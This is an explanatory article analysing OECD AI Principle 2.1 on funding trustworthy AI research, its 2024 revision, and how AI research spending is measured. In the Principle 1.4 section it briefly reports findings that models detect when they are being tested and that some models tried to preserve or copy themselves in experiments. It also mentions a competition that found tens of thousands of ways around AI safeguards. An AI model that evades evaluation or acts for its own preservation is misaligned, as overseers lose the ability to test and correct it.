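# OECD AI Principle 2.1: public and private investment in research for trustworthy AI

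## What the Recommendation is and what Principle 2.1 asks

The OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence is a statement of AI policy that several dozen governments have endorsed since May 2019. It was the first AI standard agreed between governments. Principle 2.1, one of its ten principles, is titled "Investing in AI research and development". Under it, governments agree to consider funding research that serves trustworthy AI (roughly, AI that is fair, transparent, safe and accountable) and to encourage private investors to fund it too.

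Such money could go to safety research, which aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. This includes work on alignment (making systems pursue the aims people intend), robustness, interpretability and the evaluation of dangerous abilities. It is hard to establish whether Principle 2.1 has steered any money to this work, because spending on AI research can rise without any of the increase going to safety, and safety funding can grow for reasons unrelated to the OECD.

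### The OECD and the force of its recommendations

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) dates from 1961 and has 38 member countries, most of them rich. Their governments use it to compare policies and agree on common standards. According to the background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a group of more than 50 experts from government, business, trade unions, universities and civil society met four times between September 2018 and February 2019 to work out principles for AI. An OECD committee on digital policy turned the group's work into a draft, which the OECD Council, the organisation's governing body, adopted at a meeting of ministers on 22 May 2019.

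The Recommendation has two sections. Section 1 contains five principles about what AI should be like and how the people who build and run it should behave. They cover inclusive growth and well-being; human rights and democratic values; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. Section 2 contains five recommendations to governments, on research investment (2.1), data and computing infrastructure (2.2), the policy environment (2.3), skills and jobs (2.4) and international co-operation (2.5). The OECD calls all ten "principles", which blurs the difference between standards for AI and the people behind it and advice to governments. Principle 2.1 is advice to governments about their own policies, and it concerns companies only as investors for governments to encourage.

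A country that has signed up is an "adherent". There were 42 at the start, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019): the 36 countries then in the OECD, plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. The count had reached 46 by the 2021 ministerial meeting, according to an OECD summary (2022), and was also 46 in December 2023. By then Colombia and Costa Rica had joined the OECD, and the eight non-member adherents were Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. Saudi Arabia became an adherent in June 2025. Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025) put the number of non-member adherents at ten, which makes 48 adherents in all.

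The OECD describes a Recommendation as a "political commitment", with an expectation that adherents "will do their best" to implement it. It is not legally binding, unlike a Decision, which binds every member that does not abstain when the Council adopts it. The AI Recommendation therefore has no penalties, complaints procedure or court. Its only formal check is that the digital policy committee must report to the Council from time to time on implementation. In an annual update on its standards, the OECD (2025) counted 270 legal instruments in force and noted that the vast majority of its instruments are likewise not legally binding.

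### The paragraph, clause by clause

Principle 2.1 has two parts, each a single long sentence.

Under part (a), governments "should consider long-term public investment" in research and development (R&D) and in open science. R&D, in the usual statistical sense, is creative and systematic work to increase knowledge or devise new applications of it, so a ministry that only buys an AI system is not doing R&D. Open science means making results, data and methods freely available. The Recommendation does not define "long-term", so even a three-year programme would seem to qualify.

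Under Principle 2.1, governments should "consider" public investment but "encourage" private investment, which makes the request about private investment the firmer of the two. The principle doesn't specify how to encourage it, so tax credits, matched grants and government purchasing would all qualify.

The R&D may include "interdisciplinary efforts", and its purpose is "to spur innovation in trustworthy AI". The Principle also specifies a focus on "challenging technical issues" and on the social, legal and ethical implications of AI, together with policy issues. It isn't quite clear whether this focus applies to the R&D as a whole or only to the interdisciplinary efforts. The verb "focus" is plural, so its subject cannot be "innovation". If the subject is only the interdisciplinary efforts, the remaining R&D could be about anything that spurs innovation in trustworthy AI. The intended subject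 is probably the R&D as a whole. The choice matters little in practice, because it is hard to think of AI research that addresses neither a difficult technical problem nor a social one.

Research for trustworthy AI includes research on safety, although the word "safety" does not occur in Principle 2.1. This is because governments are to carry out section 2 in a way "consistent with the principles in section 1", and Principle 1.4 is that AI systems should be robust, secure and safe. Research for trustworthy AI also includes research on fairness, transparency, accountability and inclusive growth, and the Recommendation does not rank the five.

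Under part (b), governments should consider public investment and encourage private investment in open-source tools (software whose code anyone may inspect, use and change) and open datasets (data that anyone may obtain and reuse). The datasets should be representative and should respect privacy and data protection. The stated aims are a research environment free of "harmful bias", better interoperability (the ability of different systems to work together) and more use of standards. The qualifier "long-term" appears only in part (a), so it does not apply to investment in tools and data.

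Neither part sets an amount, a share of any budget, a deadline or a minimum for safety. Read literally, the public half of the request is only to consider investment, so a government that discusses a research fund and decides against it has met the request without spending anything.

The other four recommendations to governments are firmer. All five use "should", but only 2.1 uses "should consider" for its main request.

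| Paragraph | What governments "should" do | What they should only "consider" |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 Research and development | Encourage private investment | Public investment, in research and in open tools and data |
| 2.2 AI ecosystem | Foster data, computing and other infrastructure for trustworthy AI, and access to it | Promoting mechanisms such as data trusts, which manage data on other people's behalf |
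| 2.3 Policy environment | Promote an agile policy environment; review and adapt their rules | Controlled settings for testing AI systems |
| 2.4 Skills and jobs | Work with stakeholders; take steps towards a fair transition for workers | Nothing |
| 2.5 International co-operation | Co-operate actively; promote technical standards; encourage comparable indicators | Nothing |

In 2.1 the softer verb applies to public spending, which is much of the paragraph's point. In 2.2 and 2.3 it applies to a particular tool, such as a data trust, while the goal itself gets a plain "should". The Recommendation uses a weaker verb for public spending than for almost anything else it recommends to governments, though the difference is limited because "as appropriate" weakens several of the firmer requests and none of them is binding.

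### What changed in 2024

The OECD has revised the Recommendation twice. The first revision, in November 2023, changed only the definition of an AI system. Ministers adopted the second, the *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), on 3 May 2024. It changed Principle 2.1 in three places.

In the original text of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), part (a) of Principle 2.1 covered only research and development, and part (b) covered only open datasets. In 2024, ministers added "open science" to part (a) and "open-source tools" to part (b). They also changed the kind of bias that the research environment should be free of from "inappropriate bias" to "harmful bias". They kept the verbs and heading of 2.1 but lengthened the headings of 2.2 and 2.3.

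In a report to ministers dated 24 April 2024, the OECD (2024) explained that it mentioned open science and open-source tools because both had been critical to AI's development so far. The change of adjective came from the discussion of accountability under Principle 1.5, where the OECD wanted to make clear that the bias to address is the kind that leads to unfairness or discrimination, or that reinforces stereotypes and inequalities, rather than all bias. It then changed Principle 2.1 to match.

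None of these reasons concerns safety research, although the people revising the text did consider safety. The same report discusses the worry that humans might lose control of AI systems, which had been a main topic at the AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023. The OECD responded in the section on how AI systems should work, adding a clause to Principle 1.4 on mechanisms to override, repair or decommission systems that risk causing undue harm or behave in undesired ways. It added nothing to 2.1 about funding the research that might make such mechanisms reliable. Adherents had also answered a questionnaire about advanced AI, in which they ranked governance and responsible use as their top policy priorities, followed by "safety of people" and the alignment of AI systems with human values.

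The legal text is the best place to check the current wording of Principle 2.1, because the OECD's overview web page, *Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence*, still showed the 2019 version in 2026, alongside the 2024 versions of the other four recommendations.

### The argument over loose wording

There is a good case for leaving a spending figure out of the paragraph. The adherents in December 2023 included the United States, Malta, Singapore and Peru, and no single spending floor would have been both meaningful for the United States and achievable for Peru. Legislatures also guard their budgets closely, so a text with a number might have attracted far fewer signatures. The wording was also acceptable outside the OECD. In June 2019 the G20, whose members include China, India and Russia, copied the opening of part (a) unchanged into its own AI principles.

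The other half of the case is durability. The OECD wanted a standard "flexible enough to stand the test of time", and this paragraph has more or less met that aim. Part (a) predates ChatGPT by three and a half years, and when the OECD reviewed it after the arrival of generative AI, it saw a need for additions but found nothing to withdraw. A list of research topics from 2019 would probably have aged much worse, and might well have left out testing large language models for dangerous abilities, for instance.

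The OECD also argues that its standards are effective even though they are not legally binding. It credits their "high level of implementation" to the evidence behind them, adoption by consensus, and the toolkits and periodic reviews that follow. Because this is the OECD's assessment of its own standards, on subjects as different as merger review and the illegal trade in pesticides, it is weak evidence about any single paragraph in them.

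One objection to all this is that almost any research budget satisfies Principle 2.1. Suppose a government funds a university laboratory to improve crop forecasts with machine learning and spends nothing on safety. The work is technically difficult, it could contribute to inclusive growth, and an official could in good faith call it innovation in trustworthy AI. Now suppose a second government spends the same amount on testing whether AI systems deceive their users. Both satisfy Principle 2.1 equally well, and its text gives no reason to tell the first government that something is missing.

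The argument from durability explains the vagueness about topics, but it explains the verb much less well, since "should invest" would have aged no faster than "should consider". The argument from agreement is stronger, because governments are most reluctant to commit themselves on money, and that may fully explain "consider". But it does not explain why safety goes unmentioned. The drafters could have asked governments to include safety among the subjects they fund, or to publish what they spend on it, without fixing an amount for anyone. The closest provision in the Recommendation is in Principle 2.5, which says governments should encourage internationally comparable indicators of AI research, but that too is about AI research in general.

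Some adherents have complained to the OECD that the values-based principles in section 1 are hard to turn into practical measures because they are so high-level and wide-ranging. Principle 2.1 is easier to act on, since most governments already know how to fund research, but it gives them no way to tell whether the research they fund now is too little or the wrong kind.

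## What counts as research for trustworthy AI

The Recommendation defines five terms (AI system, AI system lifecycle, AI actors, AI knowledge and stakeholders) but not "trustworthy AI", which determines what research Principle 2.1 covers. The OECD's website calls all ten paragraphs "Principles for trustworthy AI", as does the plan for the OECD's *AI Index*, a proposed measure of trustworthy AI. Defining trustworthy AI by all ten would be circular, because Principle 2.1 would then help define what it asks governments to fund. It is more sensible to take trustworthy AI to mean AI that meets the five principles of section 1.

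### What the five principles require

Under the Recommendation, the five principles are "complementary and should be considered as a whole", so an accurate system that leaks medical records is not trustworthy. Principle 1.1 covers inequality and environmental sustainability, and 1.2 covers discrimination, privacy, labour rights and safeguards against misuse. Principle 1.3 calls for people to know when they are dealing with an AI system and to be able to challenge its output. Principle 1.5 calls for developers and operators to keep data and decisions traceable and to manage risks throughout a system's life.

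Four of the five principles are about the conduct of people and organisations. No laboratory can build accountability into a model, for example, because accountability depends on who answers for the model's mistakes. Research for trustworthy AI therefore has to include law and social science as well as engineering. In one place, the preamble to the official French text, the OECD's *Recommandation révisée du Conseil sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2024), uses the narrower term "fiabilité" (reliability) where the English has "trustworthiness". Reliability is only a small part of what the five principles cover.

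Principle 1.4, on robustness, security and safety, is the only principle that directly describes what AI systems should be like. Under part (a), they should function appropriately and pose no "unreasonable" safety or security risk in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions. A chatbot that behaves well with ordinary users can still fail this requirement if criminals can easily get it to help them. The word "unreasonable" allows some risk, so judging whether a system passes requires measuring its risk, which researchers cannot yet do well. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, concluded that current tests are not good enough to rule out a given harmful capability. They cite a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI products.

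Part (b) is the 2024 clause on overriding, repairing or decommissioning systems that behave in undesired ways. Each of the three is a research problem as well as a management task:

- To override a system, its operators must notice the behaviour, and the system must not get in their way. Bengio and colleagues report that models can now often detect when someone is testing them, which makes the results less reliable. In controlled experiments, some models have tried to preserve themselves or to copy themselves elsewhere, though current systems are not capable enough to escape human control.
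- Repair may mean removing a dangerous ability from a finished model, a technique known as machine unlearning. The best methods for making the removal permanent withstand only several hundred steps of retraining by someone who wants the ability back.
- Decommissioning is easy for a system that runs on its owner's computers. It is close to impossible for a model whose weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are already on thousands of other people's machines.

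This is the closest the Recommendation comes to alignment, which Bengio and colleagues say most researchers treat in practice as "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". Part (c) of the principle is about the integrity of information.

The OECD used a more everyday idea of safety when it reviewed the older version of Principle 1.4 in 2024. Its examples of implementation included Canada's impact assessments for automated decisions, a national data inventory in Türkiye and laws on self-driving cars in six countries, none of which was a research programme.

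### The narrow and broad readings

The stated purpose of the research in Principle 2.1 is "to spur innovation in trustworthy AI". This could mean only research about trustworthiness, or any AI research whose resulting product meets the five principles. A project to make speech recognition faster would count on the broader reading if the finished system respected privacy, worked reliably and met the other requirements of the principles. On the narrower reading, it would count only if it also studied a question about trustworthiness, such as why the software misunderstands certain accents.

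Most of the wording favours the broad reading. Innovation in trustworthy AI need not be about trust, just as innovation in electric cars includes better seats as well as better batteries. The paragraph's heading, "Investing in AI research and development", doesn't mention trust. Elsewhere in section 2, trustworthy AI is clearly a class of products. Principle 2.3 is partly about moving "trustworthy AI systems" from research to deployment and encouraging "innovation and competition for trustworthy AI".

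The best evidence for the narrow reading is that the list of subjects at the end of part (a) includes the social, legal and ethical implications of AI. Research on these usually produces no AI system, so a strictly product-based reading would exclude it, which cannot be what the drafters intended. The broad reading needs an extra clause to cover this research. With that clause, it fits the text better than the narrow reading, because "challenging technical issues" is not limited to issues of trust.

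Under the broad reading, a ministry can hardly refuse any AI project that is not obviously heading for a breach of the principles, because it awards grants years before there is a product to inspect. The OECD's *A new approach to measuring government investment in AI-related R&D* in effect goes further. It quotes Principle 2.1 as its mandate, yet it counts every project that develops AI tools or uses them to contribute something new to another field, such as medicine. It excludes the routine installation of standard tools but has no test for trustworthiness. This fits poorly with the OECD's description of its principles as promoting AI that is "innovative and trustworthy", since "trustworthy" would be redundant if all innovation were trustworthy.

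So the broad reading is probably the correct one, but it is of little use for finding out whether governments fund safety.

### The overlap with safety research

Safety research has a fairly detailed published agenda. Singapore, an adherent, convened researchers in May 2026 to update the previous year's list of priorities. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of AI companies and government safety institutes. Bengio and colleagues describe the scope as technical research that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful", which is roughly the narrow reading of Principle 2.1 applied to general-purpose systems.

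They divide the work into four areas. Risk assessment includes tests for dangerous abilities and studies of how much an AI system helps a would-be attacker. Development covers methods for building safer systems and checking that they behave as specified. Control means monitoring systems in use and intervening when something goes wrong. The fourth area, societal resilience, became a separate category in 2026 because misuse and malfunctions kept increasing despite efforts to prevent them.

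The first three areas fall almost entirely within research for trustworthy AI, mainly through Principle 1.4, but some of the fourth falls outside it. One of the fourth area's priorities is better screening of commercial orders for synthetic DNA, to stop people from making pathogens with AI's help. Such screening could prevent a catastrophe, but it is hard to describe as innovation in trustworthy AI. It might barely qualify as research on a policy issue related to AI.

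A larger part of research for trustworthy AI lies outside the safety agenda. Bengio and colleagues leave out policy research and narrow systems such as self-driving cars. Most work on fairness in hiring software, workers' rights or the energy use of data centres is therefore not safety research in their sense, though all of it serves one or more of the five principles. A country could have a large and sincere programme on trustworthy AI without any safety research.

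The boundary between safety and capability research is also uncertain. Bengio and colleagues warn of "safetywashing", which means justifying work on safety grounds when it brings no net safety benefit. Their example is scalable oversight, in which weaker systems or people supervise stronger ones. It may keep a powerful model under control, but it may also help a company build models that humans cannot monitor. Under the broad reading of Principle 2.1, ordinary capability research already qualifies, so nobody would need to justify it on safety grounds.

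### Five hard cases

| Research or investment | Narrow reading | Broad reading | On the Singapore safety agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of large models | Counts | Counts | Yes |
| Fairness in credit scoring | Counts | Counts | No, as a narrow system |
| A more capable medical image classifier | Does not count, unless it studies failures | Counts | No, as a narrow system |
| A legal study of liability | Counts | Counts only with the extra clause | No, as policy research |
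| A national computing cluster open to all researchers | Does not count | Doubtful; better placed under 2.2 | Depends on who uses it |

Interpretability research examines a model's internal workings to try to explain how it arrives at its outputs. It relates most closely to Principle 1.4, because its techniques might reveal deception or other hidden faults. Some developers already use them to supplement alignment tests, although Bengio and colleagues think it unclear whether they are much better than simpler methods. The link to Principle 1.3, on transparency and explainability, is weaker. That principle is about giving affected people "plain and easy-to-understand" information, and a map of a model's internal features would not help someone whose loan application had been rejected.

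Research on fairer credit scoring clearly counts as research for trustworthy AI, because Principle 1.2 covers discrimination and Principle 1.5 covers harmful bias. It also makes the scoring system a better product. But it is not safety research in the Singapore sense, so a government that spent its whole trustworthy AI budget on such projects would satisfy the narrow reading and do nothing about loss of control.

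The medical classifier is harder to place. A system that misses fewer tumours is safer for patients, and "function appropriately" in Principle 1.4 could well include accuracy. But if accuracy is enough, nearly every improvement to an AI system counts as research on trustworthiness, and the narrow reading becomes the broad one. A workable test is what the researchers are trying to find out. Work to raise the classifier's average score would not count, but work to find out why it fails on images from another hospital's scanner would.

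Research on who pays when an AI system injures someone directly serves accountability, and part (a) explicitly mentions legal implications. It may also improve safety, even if a technical agenda leaves it out. Bengio and colleagues say that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives and accountability. Liability law is one source of those incentives.

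A computing cluster is research equipment, and whether it helps safety depends on who gets to use it. Principle 2.2 mentions computing infrastructure by name, but 2.1 does not. In the OECD's economic work, *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence*, by Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues, puts R&D in one category and data and equipment in another, and the OECD elsewhere lists computing hardware as an asset that complements R&D. In its 2024 review, however, the OECD counted the National AI Research Resource, a proposed American programme to give researchers computing power and data, under 2.1, and most other computing projects under 2.2. The text of the principles supports counting all of these projects under 2.2.

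### Open datasets and tools

Part (b) does not use the phrase "trustworthy AI", so the two readings apply to it only by analogy. On the narrow reading, a dataset or tool must help make AI trustworthy. On the broad reading, it only has to be useful to AI research and meet the conditions in the text, such as representativeness and respect for privacy.

A general government data portal qualifies only on the broad reading, if at all. The OECD counts several, including Data.gov in the United States and Canada's Open Government Portal. But a portal holds thousands of datasets on subjects from bus routes to public contracts, and much of this material has no particular connection with AI. Each dataset also has to represent some population for some purpose, so it makes little sense to ask whether a whole portal is representative.

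An open-source tool for testing models qualifies on both readings, and it is also clearly safety research if it tests for dangerous abilities. However, a developer who can read a test can train a model to pass it, and Bengio and colleagues want some evaluations to be "double-blind", so that evaluators cannot see a model's weights and developers cannot see exactly which tests evaluators run. Publishing those tests would defeat their purpose. Filters that remove child abuse material or bioweapon instructions from training data are a simpler case, because they are easy to share and no developer benefits from having such content.

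Representative health datasets are especially hard to share without compromising patients' privacy, even though they seem ideal candidates for open publication. Suppose a health ministry wants to publish 200,000 hospital records for training diagnostic systems. In one rural district, four women over eighty have the same rare disease. Even without names, a neighbour who knows one woman's age and illness might recognise her record. The ministry could delete the four records, but doing this for every small group would leave out the patients whom diagnostic systems are most likely to fail. It could publish only the records of patients who consent, but they may differ from those who refuse. Or it could keep all the records and admit only approved researchers, but then the dataset would no longer be open.

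Checking for bias worsens the conflict between collecting data and protecting privacy. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Society* (2019) describes a "data-privacy paradox", in which more data can correct a skewed sample but also exposes more people. Even when race is removed from the records, a system can pick up proxies for it, such as postcode, and the only way to detect these is to collect data on race.

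The OECD generally recommends that data be "as open as possible" and "as closed as necessary". Its *Enhancing Access to and Sharing of Data* distinguishes three levels of access: conditional access for authorised users; access on the same terms for everyone, possibly for a fee; and fully open data, which anyone may use free of charge for any purpose. Techniques such as federated learning can also help, for example by letting hospitals train a shared model without pooling their records. These are sensible ways to handle health data, but a dataset with conditions on access is not open by the OECD's own definition, so it fails part (b) if the words are taken literally. Such a dataset would probably still do more for trustworthy AI than most of the open data portals that meet part (b). It fits better under Principle 2.2, which covers the safe and ethical sharing of data.

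### Misuse of open tools

Many people who worry about AI misuse would be uneasy about a recommendation to fund open-source AI tools. Their main concern is open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Bengio and colleagues estimate that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones and link them to many incidents of misuse. Users can switch off external safeguards such as content filters. The most promising protection is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In one experiment, filtering out text on biological hazards made a model over ten times more resistant to relearning that material than standard post-training methods did.

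Part (b) arguably concerns tools and datasets, not model weights. The Recommendation's definition of "AI knowledge" supports this reading because it lists "data, code, algorithms, models" as separate items, so the drafters could have named models in Principle 2.1 but did not. A model with public weights is also not simply open-source software. According to an abstract in drwebdomain.blog's *AI Openness* (2025), an OECD paper explains that "open source", a term from software, does not fully capture the complexities of AI.

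The reply is right about the wording but less reassuring than it looks. The OECD has since said that certain AI models can count as "a complex form of data", because they encode recorded information, and that the same general principles should govern access to data and models. An official could use that argument to treat model weights as an open dataset. Software that finds holes in a model's safeguards can also be misused, since it works equally well for attackers. The requirement to carry out section 2 consistently with section 1 offers better protection. A government that paid for the release of a dangerous model's weights would find it hard to explain how anyone could later decommission the model, as Principle 1.4 requires. But open weights also make models easier for independent safety researchers to study, so the same principle is not a reason to withhold the weights of every model.

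## How governments report and how the money is measured

The OECD tracks Principle 2.1 mainly by asking governments what they have done to implement it. Its statisticians have also tried to estimate how much money goes into AI, but that work is largely separate. Neither effort has produced a total for spending on safety research.

### From national contacts to the OECD Council

Twice a year, the OECD invites an official in each country, called a national contact point, to enter new AI policies in a structured survey. Each entry is a "policy initiative", which may be a strategy, fund, institute or guideline, and the form has fields for a description, a budget and target groups. The entries go into a public database on the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, a website the OECD launched in February 2020. Governments that have not adhered to the Recommendation can also report. In January 2024, the database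 held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, including 850 from the 46 adherents and the European Union.

In 2021 the OECD published a report summarising adherents' policies, with examples for each of the five recommendations to governments. In a 2023 update it looked more closely at new AI laws. The formal report to the Council followed in April 2024, just inside the five-year limit set by the original Recommendation. Some parts of the questionnaire that fed into it got few responses. The OECD's chart of the opportunities from advanced AI is based on 17 respondents, and its chart of the risks on seven. The next Council report is due by May 2029, five years after the 2024 revision.

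This information depends on what governments choose to enter. The OECD does not describe any audit of the entries, and government contacts have little reason to report that a programme failed or that a minister cut its budget.

### What the OECD found in 2024

Adherents had linked about 290 of their 850 initiatives, roughly a third, to Principle 2.1. They had linked about 400 to Principle 2.2, more than 300 to Principle 1.1 and more than 200 to Principle 2.4. These four figures already add up to about 1,200, so many initiatives must be linked to more than one principle. For example, a national strategy with chapters on research, computing and skills would count at least three times.

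The OECD concluded that "evidence indicates progress" in implementing Principle 2.1. It used the same words about all ten principles, adding only for Principle 2.4, on skills and jobs, that governments needed to do more. Because these conclusions hardly vary, readers can learn little from them about progress on any one principle.

On money, the OECD was more candid. It called information on publicly funded AI research "imprecise and difficult to compare", and its own examples bear this out:

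- France's national AI research programme allocated €445 million between 2018 and 2022, or about €89 million a year.
- The US government requested $1.8 billion for non-defence AI R&D in 2023. The proposed National AI Research Resource would cost an estimated $2.6 billion more over 2023 to 2029.
- The European Union allocated €1 billion a year to AI, partly through its Digital Europe programme, which also pays for training in digital skills.

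The French figure is a multi-year allocation, the American ones are a request and a proposal, and the European one covers more than research. The OECD did not say how much of any of them was for research on trustworthiness or safety.

The count of 290 is no substitute for such figures, because it gives every initiative the same weight. If one government enters a €2 billion research fund and another enters a €3 million scholarship scheme, two university networks and a research roadmap with no budget, the first has one initiative and the second has four. Even if every contact filled in the budget fields, adding them up could count the same money more than once. A strategy's budget may include a fund that pays for an institute, and all three may have separate entries.

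The count also doesn't measure trustworthiness. The OECD named the creation of national AI research institutes as a key trend under Principle 2.1, and described their typical mandate as advancing AI technologies, bringing universities, companies and government together, and contributing to the country's AI sector. An institute could do all of this without running any safety projects. The clearest example of government safety research in the document, Britain's AI Safety Institute, appears under Principle 2.5, on international co-operation, so someone who read only the examples under 2.1 would miss it.

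### Fundstat: counting projects by keyword

A few years earlier, the OECD had tried to get better data on research funding with Fundstat, a method that searches summaries of government-funded research projects for terms associated with AI. *Measuring the AI content of government-funded R&D projects* (Yamashita et al., 2021) tested the method on 13 funding streams from eight countries and the European Commission. The OECD can send its code to agencies that do not publish their project data, so that they can run the search themselves.

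The researchers started from two existing lists of AI terms. To find other words that appear in similar contexts in AI journals and the funding databases, they used word2vec, which represents each word as a string of numbers. They deleted the most ambiguous candidates and divided the rest into core and non-core terms. Core terms, such as "machine learning" or "computer vision", clearly refer to AI, while non-core terms might not. For example, biologists use "neural network" for networks of living nerve cells. A project counts as AI-related if its summary contains at least one core term or at least two non-core terms.

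For example, a $1 million grant with the summary "We will use machine learning to predict wheat yields from rainfall and soil data" would count because "machine learning" is a core term. A $1 million grant for AI safety research with the summary "We will study whether a neural network can hide its aims from the people who test it" would not count if "neural network" were the only listed term in it.

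This error is probably uncommon, because most researchers who write about AI safety will use a core term somewhere in a summary. A more serious limitation is that the total doesn't distinguish the safety projects it does count from the wheat project. The researchers sorted projects by subject, using a statistical technique that groups texts by their vocabulary, but none of the five themes they arrived at is safety or trustworthiness. The themes, which contain 21 topics, are general techniques, medical applications, other applications, fields such as computer vision, and a mixed theme that covers education, training and social impact.

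Someone could search the projects already classified as AI using a second list of keywords. The list would need to be chosen carefully, because "alignment" is also a common word in genetics and "robustness" in engineering, but this would take far less work than building Fundstat did.

AI-related funding in these streams rose from $207 million in 2001 to almost $3.6 billion in 2019. The OECD warned that this overstates the growth, because some streams had no data for the earlier years. For the nine streams with data over a common period, funding rose fourfold, from $525 million in 2008 to $2.2 billion in 2018. Two American agencies, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation, accounted for over three-quarters of the AI funding the study found. These sums may be small compared with business spending on research, since a conservative official estimate put AI R&D by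 American businesses at $9 billion.

The series stops in 2019, the year ministers adopted the Recommendation, so it is a reasonable baseline for AI research funding before Principle 2.1 but contains almost nothing about the period after it. The OECD published another application of Fundstat in October 2023, on the direction of government research in general, but there does not seem to be a newer edition for AI. In September 2025 Fonteneau and colleagues still cited the 2021 study as the OECD's project-level work on AI, and they listed data mining of project databases among the methods worth pursuing.

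### The 2025 investment estimates

Fonteneau and colleagues, from the OECD and the European Commission, took the opposite approach. They started with the economy-wide total for each type of spending, mostly from national accounts, and multiplied it by a percentage meant to represent AI's share.

The estimate for German AI R&D spending in 2023, for example, is €10.8 billion. AI made up 2.5% of German patents and 15.1% of German scientific publications, an average of 8.8%. The researchers appear to have applied this average to Germany's total R&D spending of about €123 billion. They did not examine individual research projects or ask laboratories what they spent on AI.

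For the EU as a whole, the central estimate of AI investment in 2023 is €257 billion, of which about 73% was private. The range is €220 billion to €294 billion. Most of this money has nothing to do with research:

| Type of investment | EU total, 2023 | Share of total | Main basis for AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills, mostly the pay of computing specialists | €105.3 billion | 41% | University places in AI, relative to the number of computing specialists |
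| Data and equipment | €95.4 billion | 37% | AI patents relative to computing and communications patents |
| R&D | €33.4 billion | 13% | Average of AI's share of patents and of publications |
| Brands, design and company organisation | €22.9 billion | 9% | AI's share of all patents |

Public R&D, the subject of the first request in Principle 2.1, accounts for about €5.4 billion, or 2% of the total. Companies' brands account for slightly more, at €6 billion.

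The percentages also produce strange results. Lithuania's ratio was 133%, because AI patents are defined separately from computing and communications patents and it had more of them. Taken literally, this means Lithuania invested a third more in AI software than in all software. Slovenia had no AI patents, and its estimated AI investment was only €69 million, against €1.2 billion in neighbouring Croatia. When the researchers tried a different set of percentages, the EU total fell by only 6%, but Romania's rose from €3.8 billion to €6.7 billion. They describe their results as "broad estimates", which seems right. The EU total may be useful as an order of magnitude, but many of the national figures are doubtful.

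The OECD compared the €257 billion with the EU's target of €20 billion a year by 2030 and concluded that the EU had largely met the target in 2023. This comparison is too generous. The European Commission's research centre, using different definitions, had put EU investment in AI at €12.7 billion to €16 billion in 2020. Investment grew quickly after that, but most of the gap between €16 billion and €257 billion must come from the change in definitions.

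Between 2019 and 2023, estimated EU investment in software and databases for AI rose by 142%, while estimated investment in AI R&D rose by only 12.7%. These figures are in current prices, and EU prices rose by more than 12.7% over the same period, so AI research spending may well have fallen in real terms. Because AI's share of spending is itself an estimate, the figures are only weak evidence of a fall. They are stronger evidence that AI investment can grow rapidly without similar growth in AI research.

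None of these figures would change if spending shifted towards safety. If Germany moved €1 billion of its AI research spending from image generation to testing models for deception, and its researchers published as many papers as before, the estimate would stay at €10.8 billion.

The 2025 version of the international rules for national accounts is the first to mention AI explicitly. Fonteneau and colleagues expect the first national estimates under those rules by 2029 or 2030, around the time of the next Council report. Because the rules place AI within computer software, they will improve the figures for AI as an asset, but the figures still won't show the purpose of the research.

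### Why the American totals differ

The United States has more figures than most countries, and they show how much depends on definitions.

| Source of the figure | Amount | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US budget request, in the OECD's 2024 report | $1.8 billion | 2023 | Federal non-defence AI R&D, requested |
| Brookings Institution, cited by Fonteneau and colleagues | An increase of $4.6 billion | August 2022 to August 2023 | Federal AI R&D, added up project by project |
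| Fonteneau and colleagues, public part | About €23 billion | 2023 | AI R&D in government, defence, education and health |
| Fonteneau and colleagues, private part | About €66 billion | 2023 | AI R&D in all other industries |

The estimate of €23 billion is more than ten times the budget request. Defence explains some of the difference, and so does how "public" is defined. Fonteneau and colleagues classify each industry as entirely public or entirely private, regardless of who provides the money. They therefore count research at a private university or hospital as public, and research at a software company as private even if a government grant pays for it. This is a serious drawback for anyone interested in Principle 2.1, because a grant that persuaded a company to do safety research would appear, if at all, as private R&D.

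Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes another widely used set of figures in its annual AI Index, most recently the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026). The series tracks private investment in AI by country and sector, meaning money that goes into companies, which may spend it on research, chips, advertising or rent. It leaves out research that large companies fund from their own revenue. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) describes governments as building up infrastructure, data, talent and models, which is also much broader than R&D. Stanford's private totals should therefore not be added to the OECD's estimates, and a rise in either does not necessarily mean a rise in research for trustworthy AI.

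### The OECD.AI Index

In the questionnaire for the 2024 report, some adherents asked for a way to monitor and benchmark their progress. The OECD (2026) published one, the OECD.AI Index, on 19 February 2026. It is meant to measure countries' AI capabilities and track how far they have implemented the Recommendation. The index covers OECD members and combines 28 indicators, some from the Policy Observatory and some new.

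The OECD builds the Index by putting national data into a common form, estimating missing values, converting each indicator to a common scale, and then weighting and combining the results (OECD 2026, foreword). The indicators fall into five policy areas, one for each recommendation to governments, and each area has fewer than six indicators on average.

Neither the foreword nor the OECD's summaries of the Index mention an indicator for safety research or for research on trustworthy AI. Probably none of the 28 indicators isolates either one, because an indicator needs comparable data from most of the OECD's 38 members, and the OECD's existing measures of research, including publications, patents and project keywords, treat AI as a single subject. A high score for research investment is therefore best taken as a sign of a large AI research sector.

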